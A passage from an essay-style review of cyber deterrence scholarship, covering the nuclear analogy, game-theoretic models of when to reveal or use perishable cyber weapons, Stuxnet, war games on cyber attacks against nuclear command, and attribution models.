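The most obvious attraction of cyber weapons was that they did not seem to kill people. Robert Schmidle, a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, wrote with two co-authors that "no one has ever been killed by a cyber capability", in a chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017). They compared cyber capabilities to non-lethal weapons like pepper spray and rubber bullets, partly because the effects of cyber capabilities may be reversible. Crosston called cyber defence "relatively bloodless", though he accepted that crippling a country's infrastructure would almost certainly make civilians suffer.

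The blackout that hit northeastern North America in August 2003 gives some idea of how a cyber attack on a power grid could cause harm. It was an accident that began after a technician left an alarm system switched off and power lines sagged onto tree branches. More than 50 million people lost electricity. After two days, it had led to 11 deaths and an estimated $6 billion in costs, according to *An Evaluation of the Analogy Between Nuclear and Cyber Deterrence*, an undergraduate thesis at Stanford (Cirenza, 2015).

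Cyber weapons were also cheap, and a large state could use them to attack another continent almost instantly without sending soldiers. Crosston, drawing on an article by the American deputy defense secretary William Lynn, wrote that a dozen determined programmers could threaten the American military's logistics network. They would cost very little compared with the duplicate underground factories that a virtual nuclear arsenal might need. But cyber weapons were cheap for everyone, so a government that relied on cyber deterrence would have to deter many more opponents.

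Farnsworth, in *Is There A Place For Nuclear Deterrence in Cyberspace?*, thought that closer integration would make states less likely to attack each other's networks, because the economic damage to both would be too great. Such mutual dependence gives states a good reason for restraint even if nobody makes a threat. It may even make a threat to retaliate less believable, since the retaliating state would share the damage.

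Libicki (2009), in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, pointed out that both sides would probably survive a cyber exchange. A government that has lost its banking system for a week will still exist next year, so it may rationally retaliate to discourage the next attack. A less deadly threat can therefore also be easier to believe, and cyber deterrence suffers less from the commitment problem than nuclear deterrence does.

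### Retaliation that has to be repeated

Libicki's main criticism is that cyber deterrence has to work repeatedly between states that can hit back, because an attacker that survives retaliation can attack again. A single failure of nuclear deterrence would change the world so much that the old threats might no longer apply. Police also have to deter criminals repeatedly, but they can usually do so from a much stronger position.

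A cyber attack is hard to repeat because it depends on a flaw in the target's systems. Once an attack reveals that a flaw exists, engineers try to repair it or route around it, and the next attack needs another flaw. Leaders who have suffered retaliation once may therefore believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are now safe.

Suppose the first retaliation would do a state 20 units of harm, and repairs would halve the harm from the second. If a state that attacks has a 0.8 chance of being punished and a state that holds back has none, the expected punishment falls from 16 to 8, so it no longer outweighs an attack worth 10. As Libicki noted, the original attacker also uses up its own methods, so the value of attacking may fall too. Game theorists later modelled how secrecy and the loss of usable flaws affect such threats.

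A government would also struggle to predict the effects of its retaliation. In tests, the same attack can have very different effects each time, because a computer's internal state is always changing. An attack might do nothing, or it might spread to systems the planners didn't know about. The damage may also be hard to see. Bomb damage to a refinery is obvious, but it may take much longer to discover that someone has altered the refinery's control software so that its petrol slowly ruins engines. According to the RAND study, the worst outcome for the retaliating state would be to announce retaliation, carry it out and find that nobody had noticed.

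Even if retaliation worked, it might start a wider conflict. The victim could respond with bombs, particularly if it expected to lose a contest of cyber attacks. For a time, Russia officially reserved the right to answer a strategic cyber attack with any strategic weapon it had. Private hackers might also join in and continue after both governments wanted to stop. The retaliating state could then promise to stop its own attacks but not those of the hackers, which weakens the assurance that deterrence requires.

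The proposals also raised a domestic problem, because private companies own most of America's critical infrastructure. Customers or regulators may hold a power company responsible if hackers cause a blackout. But if the government treats the attack as an act of war, the company can regard it as beyond its control, like abnormal weather, and has less reason to spend money on security.

Cyber deterrence looked safer in one important respect than deterrence based on the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons, because a first strike could not destroy the ability to retaliate. An attacker could hope to stop a rival from rearming by bombing its factories, but a hacker needs little more than a computer and a network connection. A government therefore had less reason to attack early or rush its retaliation, though it might still be tempted to use a flaw in a rival's computers before someone repaired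 it.

Libicki advised the United States to consider diplomacy, economic pressure and prosecution before relying on threats of cyber retaliation. In *Retaliatory Deterrence in Cyberspace*, Sterner replied to sceptics in general that they had modelled deterrence too closely on the Cold War, and that other approaches could still contribute to security. This was a fair point, since deterrence can be useful without preventing every attack. But the example of police and criminals offers only limited support, because a state facing an equal lacks the advantages police have over criminals.

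### Cirenza's comparison and the Defense Science Board

Officials continued to compare cyber weapons to nuclear weapons. John Kerry, at his 2013 confirmation hearing for secretary of state, called the cyber threat a "21st century nuclear weapons equivalent". General Fang Fenghui, the Chinese chief of general staff, said that the effects of losing control of internet security could be no less than those of a nuclear bomb. Foreign Policy's *How the United States Can Win the Cyberwar of the Future* (2015) reported that the idea of returning to Cold War deterrence remained popular in Congress.

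Cirenza believed in the analogy when he began his thesis, but changed his mind. He asked each interviewee about it. Most senior policymakers, along with the people furthest from the subject, thought it made sense, but the people closest to the subject rejected it. These were interviews rather than a survey, so they are weak evidence of how common each view was.

In *The flawed analogy between nuclear and cyber deterrence* (2016), Cirenza wrote that cyber weapons lacked three things that had made nuclear deterrence stable. The first was the destructive power of a single weapon. Stuxnet, the largest known cyber weapon to have caused physical damage, had broken about a thousand centrifuges. The second was certainty that the weapon would work. A routine software update can block a cyber attack that would have succeeded the day before. The third was a broad and informed debate about how states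 should use the weapons. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told Cirenza that nobody had begun to write the cyber equivalent of Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War*.

The lack of debate seems the least serious of these differences. Kahn's book appeared about fifteen years after Hiroshima, so a lack of settled doctrine may show only that the weapons are new. More discussion would not make a cyber attack as destructive or as certain as a nuclear one. Cirenza allowed that the analogy might improve if societies came to depend more on computers, the strongest cyber weapons became reliable, and only a few states had them and agreed on how to use them. He thought it more likely that the ability to do great damage would spread to many actors that are hard to trace.

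A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already concluded in a 2013 report that defences alone could not stop a top-tier cyber power. It recommended investing in cyber and conventional forces, but said that nuclear weapons should "remain the ultimate response and anchor the deterrence ladder". This is the opposite of the hope that cyber weapons could replace nuclear ones, because the United States would rely on nuclear weapons to deter other states from the gravest cyber attacks, such as those that brought down aircraft, cut off water and power, and caused large loss of life.

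Farnsworth called the advice disproportionate and hard to believe. He argued that even a blackout along the whole East Coast would do far less harm than a few nuclear bombs on American cities, and that if a missile strike on a power plant did not justify a nuclear response, neither did a cyber attack on the same plant. He also warned that the policy would give other countries a new reason to want nuclear weapons. The policy conflicted with the Obama administration's promise, in its 2010 review of nuclear policy, to keep reducing the role of nuclear weapons in deterring non-nuclear attacks. Former officials Richard Clarke and Steve Andreasen feared that Russia and China would copy the policy.

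Elbridge Colby, a defence analyst, replied to Clarke and Andreasen in *Cyberwar and the Nuclear Option*, published in The National Interest. He argued that a cyber attack large enough to threaten the country's survival might also cripple its conventional forces, leaving nuclear weapons as the only serious response. He also argued that such an attack would be essentially unmistakable, and that the policy would permit a nuclear response without requiring one. The task force also wanted to protect nuclear command systems especially well, so that a president would have time to examine the evidence.

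Colby's argument is reasonable for an attack on that scale, but a nuclear response also requires knowing who is responsible, and even an unmistakable attack may not reveal that. By 2016, no cyber attack had come close to causing such destruction. A nuclear threat was too extreme to be believable against the attacks that states were carrying out, so governments were left with the less certain forms of retaliation that Libicki had criticised.

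## Cyber threats that weaken when revealed: models and experiments, 2014 to 2023

Libicki had pointed out that a cyber attack is hard to repeat, because the victim repairs the flaw that let the attacker in. A government can also lose a cyber weapon just by threatening to use it. The rival has to believe the weapon is real for the threat to work, and the surest way to convince the rival is to show how the weapon would get into its computers. The rival's engineers can then repair the flaw. If the government keeps the weapon secret, it will probably go on working, but it cannot deter a rival who doesn't know about it.

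*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) treats the weakening of cyber threats when they are revealed as an extreme form of a commitment problem that affects all armed forces. In 1941 Japan could not use its planned attack on Pearl Harbor as a bargaining threat, because the United States could not credibly promise to leave its fleet exposed once it knew of the plan. Nuclear missiles have much less of this problem. Soviet leaders paraded theirs through Red Square and let satellites photograph the bases, since knowing about a missile does little to help stop it. Cyber weapons are at the other extreme. Buyers paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, but it was worth almost nothing once it became public.

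A rival has little reason to believe a government that claims to have a cyber weapon but gives no details, because a government without one could make the same claim. Suppose a rival would gain 10 from some act and lose 20 if the threatened cyber attack worked. Let b be its belief that the weapon exists, and f the chance that the weapon still works after everything its owner has disclosed. If the owner is sure to retaliate, the expected punishment is 20bf, so deterrence requires bf to be more than one half. A vague claim might give b = 0.3 and f = 1, for an expected punishment of 6. A full demonstration would raise b to 1 but might cut f to 0.1, which reduces the expected punishment to 2. Disclosing some details might make both 0.6, for an expected punishment of 7.2. All three are less than the 10 the rival would gain. A missile shown in a parade, with b = 1 and f = 0.95, would deter the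 rival, because the same loss of 20 gives an expected punishment of 19.

The value of f can be higher. Gartzke and Lindsay mention hardware implants that a victim might find but could not remove before a crisis ended. Criminals who encrypt a company's files for ransom reveal their attack completely, but they still get paid if the ransom is lower than the cost of repairing the damage. A reputation for skill can also help, because it makes a rival expect weapons it has not seen. The United States probably gained some of this reputation from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leak of National Security Agency documents, although American officials had wanted neither to happen.

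### When to use a weapon that may not last

The owner of a secret cyber weapon also has to decide how long to keep it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) modelled this decision by adapting a 1979 model by Axelrod, a political scientist, of when to spring a surprise. One use of the earlier model was to decide when a spy agency should use a double agent, whom it wants to save for an important deception but may lose if it waits too long.

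In the cyber version, the owner knows the current stakes and how often stakes of each size come up, but it can't predict when they will be high or low. The weapon's persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work in the next period (say, next year) if the owner doesn't use it now. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work then if the owner does use it now. The owner sets a threshold and uses the weapon whenever the stakes are at least that high.

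Let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and E their average size when they do. Let w be the discount factor, which is 0.9 if a gain next year is worth 90 percent of the same gain today. Finally, let V be the value of owning a working weapon. With probability q the owner uses the weapon, gains E on average, and has a chance S of starting next year with a weapon again worth V. With probability 1 − q it waits, gains nothing now, and has a chance P of keeping the weapon. So

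V = q(E + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV.

V appears on both sides because a weapon that survives the year leaves its owner where it started. Collecting the terms gives

V = qE / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

In this example, the stakes each year are the roll of a six-sided die, with w = 0.9 and S = 0.5. The table gives V for every possible threshold, first for a durable weapon and then for a perishable one.

| Use the weapon on a roll of | q | E | V if P = 0.9 | V if P = 0.6 |
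|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 | 3.5 | 6.36 | **6.36** |
| 2 or more | 5/6 | 4 | 6.80 | 6.23 |
| 3 or more | 2/3 | 4.5 | **6.98** | 5.77 |
| 4 or more | 1/2 | 5 | 6.76 | 4.95 |
| 5 or more | 1/3 | 5.5 | 5.91 | 3.74 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 4.00 | 2.11 |

The owner of the durable weapon should wait until the stakes reach 3, while the owner of the perishable one should use it at once, however low the stakes. Using a weapon lowers its chance of survival from P to S, so the owner loses w(P − S)V in future value and should strike only when the stakes exceed that loss. The loss is about 2.5 for the durable weapon and 0.6 for the perishable one. Axelrod and Iliev's own example sets stealth at half of persistence. The figures differ, but the best threshold still rises with persistence, from 1 when persistence is low to 4 when the weapon is certain to last if unused.

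Greater stealth, unlike greater persistence, gives an owner less reason to save the weapon, because the owner is more likely to keep it after using it. Owners should wait longer when the highest stakes are rare but enormous. If the die pays 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the owner of the durable weapon should wait for a 5. A country that has suffered only minor attacks in peacetime therefore can't conclude that its rivals have nothing worse.

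Axelrod and Iliev did not set out to study deterrence, but their model implies that revealing a weapon to make a threat can give its owner a reason to use it at once. If a government discloses enough about its weapon to lower persistence from 0.9 to 0.6, the weapon loses only 9 percent of its value, but the best policy changes from waiting to immediate use. A rival that understands this may expect an attack soon after the threat whether it complies or not. Disclosure therefore raises r in the earlier inequality, the chance of punishment without an offence, and weakens the assurance that deterrence needs. The effect would be smaller if the unused weapon did deter, because the model leaves out anything the owner gains from the threat alone. The model also has only one player, and Axelrod and Iliev left the case where both sides hold such weapons to later work.

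Estimates of persistence were rough. Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that independent researchers rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years, which would put persistence close to 1 for a weapon relying on one such flaw. A weapon that needs several flaws is less persistent. If each of four flaws has an independent 90 percent chance of lasting another year, the chance that all four last is 66 percent. A growing market for zero-days also lowers persistence, because more people look for the same flaws and may sell them to the intended target. Axelrod and Iliev expected this to lead governments to use their weapons sooner.

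### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, used four zero-days to load itself from a memory stick, spread between computers that shared a printer, and take full control of a machine. Because it relied on so many zero-days, its persistence was probably low. Its designers put great effort into stealth. The malware made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts, which wore them down without destroying them at once, while the control panel kept showing normal speeds. It escaped detection for 17 months.

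Stuxnet disabled about a thousand centrifuges, only a fifth of the plant's total, and Iran seems to have repaired them within two months. Axelrod and Iliev therefore thought the attack had probably delayed Iran by about six months. Any such figure is open to dispute because it depends on a guess about how fast a secretive programme would have advanced without the attack. The weapon had taken years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Gartzke and Lindsay, and within weeks of its discovery engineers had patched the flaws it exploited.

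The case fits the timing model, in which early use is best when the stakes are high and the weapon has poor persistence and good stealth. But this is weak evidence, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the stakes, persistence and stealth after they knew what the attackers had done. They also applied the model to China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, and then it and other importers invested in mines elsewhere. China's hold over the market would probably have lasted for years if unused, so under the model China should have saved it for something more important, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded that it had probably acted too soon. They may be right, but if they count a state that follows the model as support for it and a state that departs from it as mistaken, the cases are a weak test of the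 model, which is better as advice than as a prediction.

Stuxnet is also a poor example of deterrence, because its makers never threatened Iran with it. Keeping it secret let them do some damage but gave them no bargaining power. To make a threat believable, they would have had to show that they could reach computers with no internet connection, and Iran would then have searched those computers.

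### Hidden attacks on nuclear forces

Gartzke and Lindsay were most worried about cyber weapons aimed at nuclear command systems, the sensors, headquarters and communications that a government needs to detect an attack and order a launch. One precedent was an alleged American programme called CANOPY WING, on which an East German intelligence officer obtained documents. It was meant to disrupt Soviet communications just before an attack, using methods that included microscopic carbon fibres to short-circuit equipment and computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. Like malware that disables weapons only temporarily, such a plan makes little sense unless an attack on the weapons follows at once. An enemy that restored its communications would also learn how it had lost them.

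Others feared that a state discovering such an intrusion would fire its missiles while it still could. Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, raised this objection to American plans for "left of launch" missile defence, which would disable missiles before they took off. Russia and China can count interceptors and see that there are too few to stop a large attack, but nobody can count cyber weapons. The United States would find it almost impossible to reassure them, even if it had aimed its cyber weapons only at North Korea.

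Gartzke and Lindsay argue that an intrusion is more dangerous if the target government doesn't discover it. That government will go on making threats it can no longer carry out, against a rival that knows it has no need to back down. If the government learned that its missiles may not work, it might panic, but it might also compromise.

*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, puts this idea into the game of Chicken. One or both players may secretly have a way to disable the other's missiles before launch, and neither can be sure about the other. The payoffs from the earlier territorial dispute can show how such a game works. Normally each side gets 0 if both stand firm and they go to war. If A has secretly disabled B's missiles, A wins that war at some cost, for a payoff of 2, and the table becomes:

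| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A stands firm | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |

A now does better by standing firm whatever B does. If B knows about the sabotage, it gives way, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0, and A's advantage does not lead to war.

Now suppose B puts the chance of sabotage at x and expects A to give way if there has been no sabotage. B's expected payoff is 3(1 − x) if it stands firm and 2(1 − x) + x, or 2 − x, if it gives way, so standing firm is better whenever x is below one half. If x is 30 percent, B will therefore stand firm, and if the sabotage is real the two sides will go to war. A would rather have B give way, which is worth 3 to A, than win the war, which is worth 2. But if A proves that it has disabled the missiles, B can repair them, and if A merely says so, B knows that A would say the same without the weapon.

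If x is above one half, B gives way and the crisis ends peacefully. More suspicion can therefore make war less likely. Soper (2019), in *A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game*, found a similar result in a related model. When only one side has a strong cyber capability and both know it, it is stabilising. When the sides are uncertain, it can either stabilise or destabilise, depending on their prior beliefs about each other. When both sides have strong capabilities, war becomes more likely whatever they know.

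If B discovers the intrusion during a crisis and can't repair the damage in time, A has a brief chance to extract concessions, though B may go back on them once its missiles work again. B may also decide to fire whatever it has left. If B repairs the damage, the military balance is what it was before, but B has learned something alarming about A's intentions. B might also wrongly believe it has found an intrusion, and make concessions to an A that was bluffing. Gartzke and Lindsay thought these dangers were greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is more likely to succeed without detection, and the weak one may rely on its few weapons to make up for its other weaknesses.

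All this assumes that such an attack is feasible. Lindsay (2019) himself later stressed how difficult it is to get into a nuclear command system remotely and control it secretly.

### Independent failures and shared flaws

A large arsenal normally protects a state against unreliable weapons. If a state has 100 missiles, and each has a 95 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own, such as a bad engine or a corroded wire, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. An attacker would therefore face a 99.4 percent chance that at least one works.

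If instead all 100 depend on the same software, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of disabling it, the chance that any missile works is 5 percent. The average number of working missiles is five in both cases, but with independent failures the number is nearly always around five, while with a shared flaw it is usually zero and occasionally 100.

In the earlier nuclear game, a disarming strike was worth attempting only if its chance of success was above 89 percent. The attacker has almost no chance of avoiding retaliation if the missiles fail independently, but a 95 percent chance if they share a flaw, so only the shared flaw makes the strike worth attempting. Building more missiles of the same kind would not help the defender, because they would have the same flaw. Separate control systems would help, because the attacker would have to disable every one of them, just as the malware discussed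 earlier would have to work against missiles, bombers and submarines.

The attacker would also have to trust its own estimate of 95 percent. It can't test the attack on the real system without risking discovery, and if it has misjudged the software, it may face the entire arsenal. A cautious government would hesitate, but officials, officers and students put in this position in a war game showed little such caution.

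### The war games

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a war game played by 580 people in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020. Most sessions were in person, at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory. About 71 percent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 kinds of action. Nobody played the neighbour, and the second scenario came next regardless of what the team had done in the first.

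Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first group had an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The second had a "vulnerability", meaning that the neighbour had the same kind of weapon, according to intelligence reports. The third group had both, and the fourth had neither. The descriptions of the two weapons were nearly identical, including the uncertainties, so any difference in how players treated them came from the players rather than the descriptions.

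| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, about eight of the 97 teams did, and all of them had an exploit. With numbers this small, the gap between 21 and 11 percent could easily be luck. But if exploits made no difference, the chance that all the teams that launched a nuclear attack would have one is well under 1 percent.

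The results go against the fear that vulnerable states will fire first. Many players on vulnerable teams reported that their weakness made them more careful about nuclear weapons, since they could not be sure that their own would work. In the vulnerability-only group, 60 percent of players said this in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second. People in a three-hour game don't feel the fear that real leaders would, so the finding doesn't rule out panic in a real crisis. But it suggests that overconfidence deserves at least as much attention.

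The teams with exploits were confident in them. Among teams with only an exploit, 45 percent used it in the first scenario and 82 percent in the second. This roughly fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which the owner of a perishable weapon should use it once the stakes are high enough, and some players said they were saving it for later. More surprisingly, about 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario.

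In the second scenario, 43 teams also described plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber attack, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only four planned to do without it. Gartzke and Lindsay had predicted this combination, because a temporary advantage is worth most when a state quickly makes it permanent.

The games also come close to testing cyber deterrence. Teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability knew that the neighbour could respond with a cyber attack of its own. In the first scenario they used their exploit about half as often as teams with only an exploit, and 23 percent of their players said that the vulnerability had limited their use of cyber attacks. In the second scenario the restraint disappeared, and 92 percent of these teams used the exploit. Some said they did so because of their vulnerability, hoping to stop a nuclear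 attack that they might not be able to answer.

These teams already believed the neighbour's weapon was real, and their instructions gave them no known way to repair the flaw. So the game had removed the dilemma of whether to reveal the weapon, but the threat still failed when it mattered most. Many vulnerable teams planned to repair the flaw anyway. Harknett argued in 1996 that cyber threats are weak because their targets expect to be able to reduce the damage, and these players expected this even though their briefing gave them no reason to.

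Other teams tried to protect their deterrent by authorising lower-ranking commanders to launch or by automating the launch, and some wanted to announce this as a warning. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour attacked only the command system. There is some evidence that such a warning could work. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) presented British members of parliament and members of the public with imaginary Russian nuclear threats over Estonia, and found somewhat inconsistent signs that automated threats were more believable or effective than others. But a state that automates its launch orders to guard against hackers makes an accidental nuclear war more likely.

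Schneider and colleagues made the exploit more powerful than any real one is likely to be. They reasoned that if even this weapon did not affect the players, weaker ones would not either. It did affect them, so the games can't show how a government would behave with a cyber weapon it considered unreliable. The games also had no opponent to respond, so a team could not lose its exploit by boasting about it. In *Researchers develop a tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence*, Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, describes a game that its researchers built. Players can threaten each other with cyber attacks and may weaken an attack by revealing it.

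### When revealing a secret weapon pays

Most scholars concluded that states had little reason to reveal weapons that depend on secrecy. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) argued that the case for revealing them varies with the circumstances and is strongest in a peacetime rivalry that lasts for decades. A state at war needs its secret weapons to work, but in such a rivalry it may gain more by revealing them to impress its opponent and allies, and it has time to replace any that stop working as a result.

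They proposed asking whether the state could replace the weapon with another that does the same job, and whether the rival would respond effectively once it knew about the weapon. A state should hide a unique weapon that the rival can easily defeat, and can reveal a replaceable one when the rival is likely to respond slowly or badly. Their main evidence is a long case study of American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines.

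An earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), gave shorter examples. American leaders in the 1960s kept their success in tracking Soviet submarines secret, fearing that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union did respond, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. The case for secrecy was even clearer with CANOPY WING, since the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, however, the Reagan administration released recordings of Soviet air defence radio to prove that Moscow was lying about the Korean airliner its forces had shot down. This revealed that the United States could listen in, but it had other ways to do so, and the Soviet air defence forces were powerful enough to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

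In the numerical example at the start, a full demonstration failed because it cut f to 0.1. If the rival's engineers are so slow that f stays at 0.7, the expected punishment is 14, which exceeds the rival's gain of 10, so deterrence works. Having replacements also helps. A government with ten similar weapons can sacrifice one in a demonstration, and the rival may then believe in the other nine without knowing how to stop them.

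A state can also try to show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently managed this in the 1980s with stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar. It let the Soviet Union learn that the technology was real, but fed Soviet spies misleading details about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence that the Soviet Union had built a system to counter it. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long, Holmes (2020) argued more generally that a government need not choose between full secrecy and full disclosure. He added that secrecy has military drawbacks too, because forces that can never practise realistically with a weapon may use it badly.

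This trick is harder with software. A stealth aircraft that flies past a radar and returns home leaves nothing for the other side to take apart. But a cyber attack that proves it can switch off a system usually leaves traces there that investigators can work backwards from.

By Green and Long's tests, the most frightening cyber weapons are therefore the worst ones to reveal. A hidden route into an isolated missile command system may have taken years to establish, the owner may have no other, and the target would do almost anything to close it once it knew. An owner loses less by revealing a weapon that exploits common software. Researchers found more than 400 serious flaws in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome between 2009 and 2012, so another was usually available. Repairs were also often slow. A study that Axelrod and Iliev cite found that about 30 percent of publicly known flaws remained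 open after a month. But attacks on ordinary office computers are also the kind that a determined government can most easily tolerate.

Even a government that wants to reveal a weapon may struggle to decide which one. Because of strict secrecy rules, very few American officials know about all the country's hidden capabilities, and those few are too busy to plan how to use them. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many participants learned only that some secret weapon existed and would work. One organiser called this "magic pixie dust". Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage". Green and Long wanted a single committee, with its own staff and wide access to secret programmes, to decide which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

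## Deterring an attacker who may not be identified, 2015 to 2023

A government that has decided which cyber weapons to reveal and which to hide still has to know whom to use them against. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts a case from 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. The Pentagon discovered that someone was taking sensitive data from its computers, in intrusions that came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

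Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, divides attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, into identifying the machines, the people involved and the party ultimately responsible, and notes that naming that party is partly a legal and political judgement. When a flood of traffic overwhelmed Estonian websites in 2007, many people blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Estonia eventually fined one person, an Estonian citizen who was ethnically Russian, but that did not settle whether anyone in Moscow had wanted the attack.

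A victim that misses an attack, or blames the wrong state for it, lowers q, the attacker's chance of punishment in the inequality pG < (q − r)C. Iran missed Stuxnet for more than a year and suspected faulty parts. A false alarm can raise r, the chance of punishment for a state that has held back. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. Fear of such mistakes also lowers q by making governments hesitate to retaliate. Attackers can exploit the confusion by imitating someone else. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

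### The Blame Game

Sometimes a victim knows who attacked it and says nothing. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrian government did not at first acknowledge the attack. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) built a model of whether to blame an attacker, called the Blame Game. Their co-author Robert Axelrod had also worked on the model of when to use a perishable cyber weapon.

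The game has an attacker, A, and a victim, B. A is vulnerable if B can hurt it by blaming it. A may be invulnerable because nobody can trace the attack convincingly, or because B has no suitable way to respond. A knows whether it is vulnerable. B is called "knowledgeable" if it knows this too. Otherwise B has only an estimate, v, of the chance that A is vulnerable. A has only an estimate, k, of the chance that B is knowledgeable. A moves first and gains G if it attacks. B then either blames A, which can mean anything from a public accusation to a counterattack, or stays silent.

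The table gives B's payoffs from its response, leaving out the damage from the attack itself, which B has suffered either way.

| | A is vulnerable | A is not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable B blames A | g | −c |
| Knowledgeable B stays silent | −N | −N |
| Uninformed B blames A | g | −C |
| Uninformed B stays silent | −n | −n |

If A is vulnerable, it also loses an amount l when B blames it. If A is invulnerable, blame does it no harm and makes B look weak or reckless. B looks worse if it had little evidence, so its loss in that case, C, is at least as large as its loss with better evidence, c. B also loses by staying silent, because the public may ask why its government did nothing. This loss is greater if the government clearly knows who is responsible, so N, the loss in that case, is at least as large as n, the loss otherwise.

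A knowledgeable B always blames a vulnerable attacker. Against an invulnerable one, it gains by tolerating the attack whenever N is less than c. If silence costs 2 and an empty accusation costs 3, B should say nothing. An uninformed B expects vg − (1 − v)C from blaming A and −n from silence, so it should blame A only if

v > (C − n)/(g + C).

With g = 4, C = 6 and n = 1, B has to be more than 50 percent sure that A is vulnerable. If public anger raises n to 3, the threshold falls to 30 percent, though B has learned nothing new about A.

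An invulnerable A always attacks. If a vulnerable A expects B to blame it in any case, it attacks only if G is more than l. If it expects an uninformed B to stay silent, only a knowledgeable B would blame it, so it attacks when kl is less than G, where k is its estimate of the chance that B is knowledgeable. With G = 3 and l = 10, it attacks when k is below 30 percent.

Edwards and colleagues explain Syria's silence by arguing that Israel was invulnerable and that an accusation without a response would have hurt Syria more than saying nothing. They explain in the same way why Japan did not directly accuse China during the 2010 rare-earths dispute. In 2016, public pressure made silence more damaging until the United States blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, even though President Obama doubted that public shaming would have much effect on Moscow. These explanations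 have the same weakness as the case studies of Axelrod's timing model. Nobody measured N or c beforehand, so almost any response would fit some choice of values.

They also conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution. This is clearly right against an invulnerable attacker, which doesn't care whether the victim knows. But their own results show that, in the example above, a vulnerable attacker that was counting on the victim's ignorance will hold back if better attribution raises k from 20 to 40 percent.

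A large difference in attribution ability gives the weaker state a reason to attack first. If it cannot tell whether blaming its rival would hurt the rival, it is likely to become a victim, so it may strike first because it has little to lose. A third party can also start a conflict between two states. If it attacks B, and B wrongly blames A and retaliates, A has to decide how to respond to B. A government can sometimes reduce this danger by holding one party responsible for another's attacks. After a smaller group fired rockets from Gaza in 2008, Israel announced that it would hold Hamas responsible for any attack from the territory, which gave Hamas a reason to restrain other groups.

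### Two suspects and Bayes' rule

The Blame Game has only one suspect, but the model by Baliga and colleagues allows any number. Chance gives at most one potential attacker an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows what the attack would be worth to it. If it attacks, the defender may see a clue that points more or less strongly to someone, or may notice nothing. Clues can also appear when nobody has attacked. The defender then estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty and decides whom to punish. Punishing a guilty suspect brings the defender a benefit of y, between 0 and 1, while punishing an innocent one brings a loss of 1 − y. The defender therefore retaliates against a suspect only if the probability of guilt is above 1 − y.

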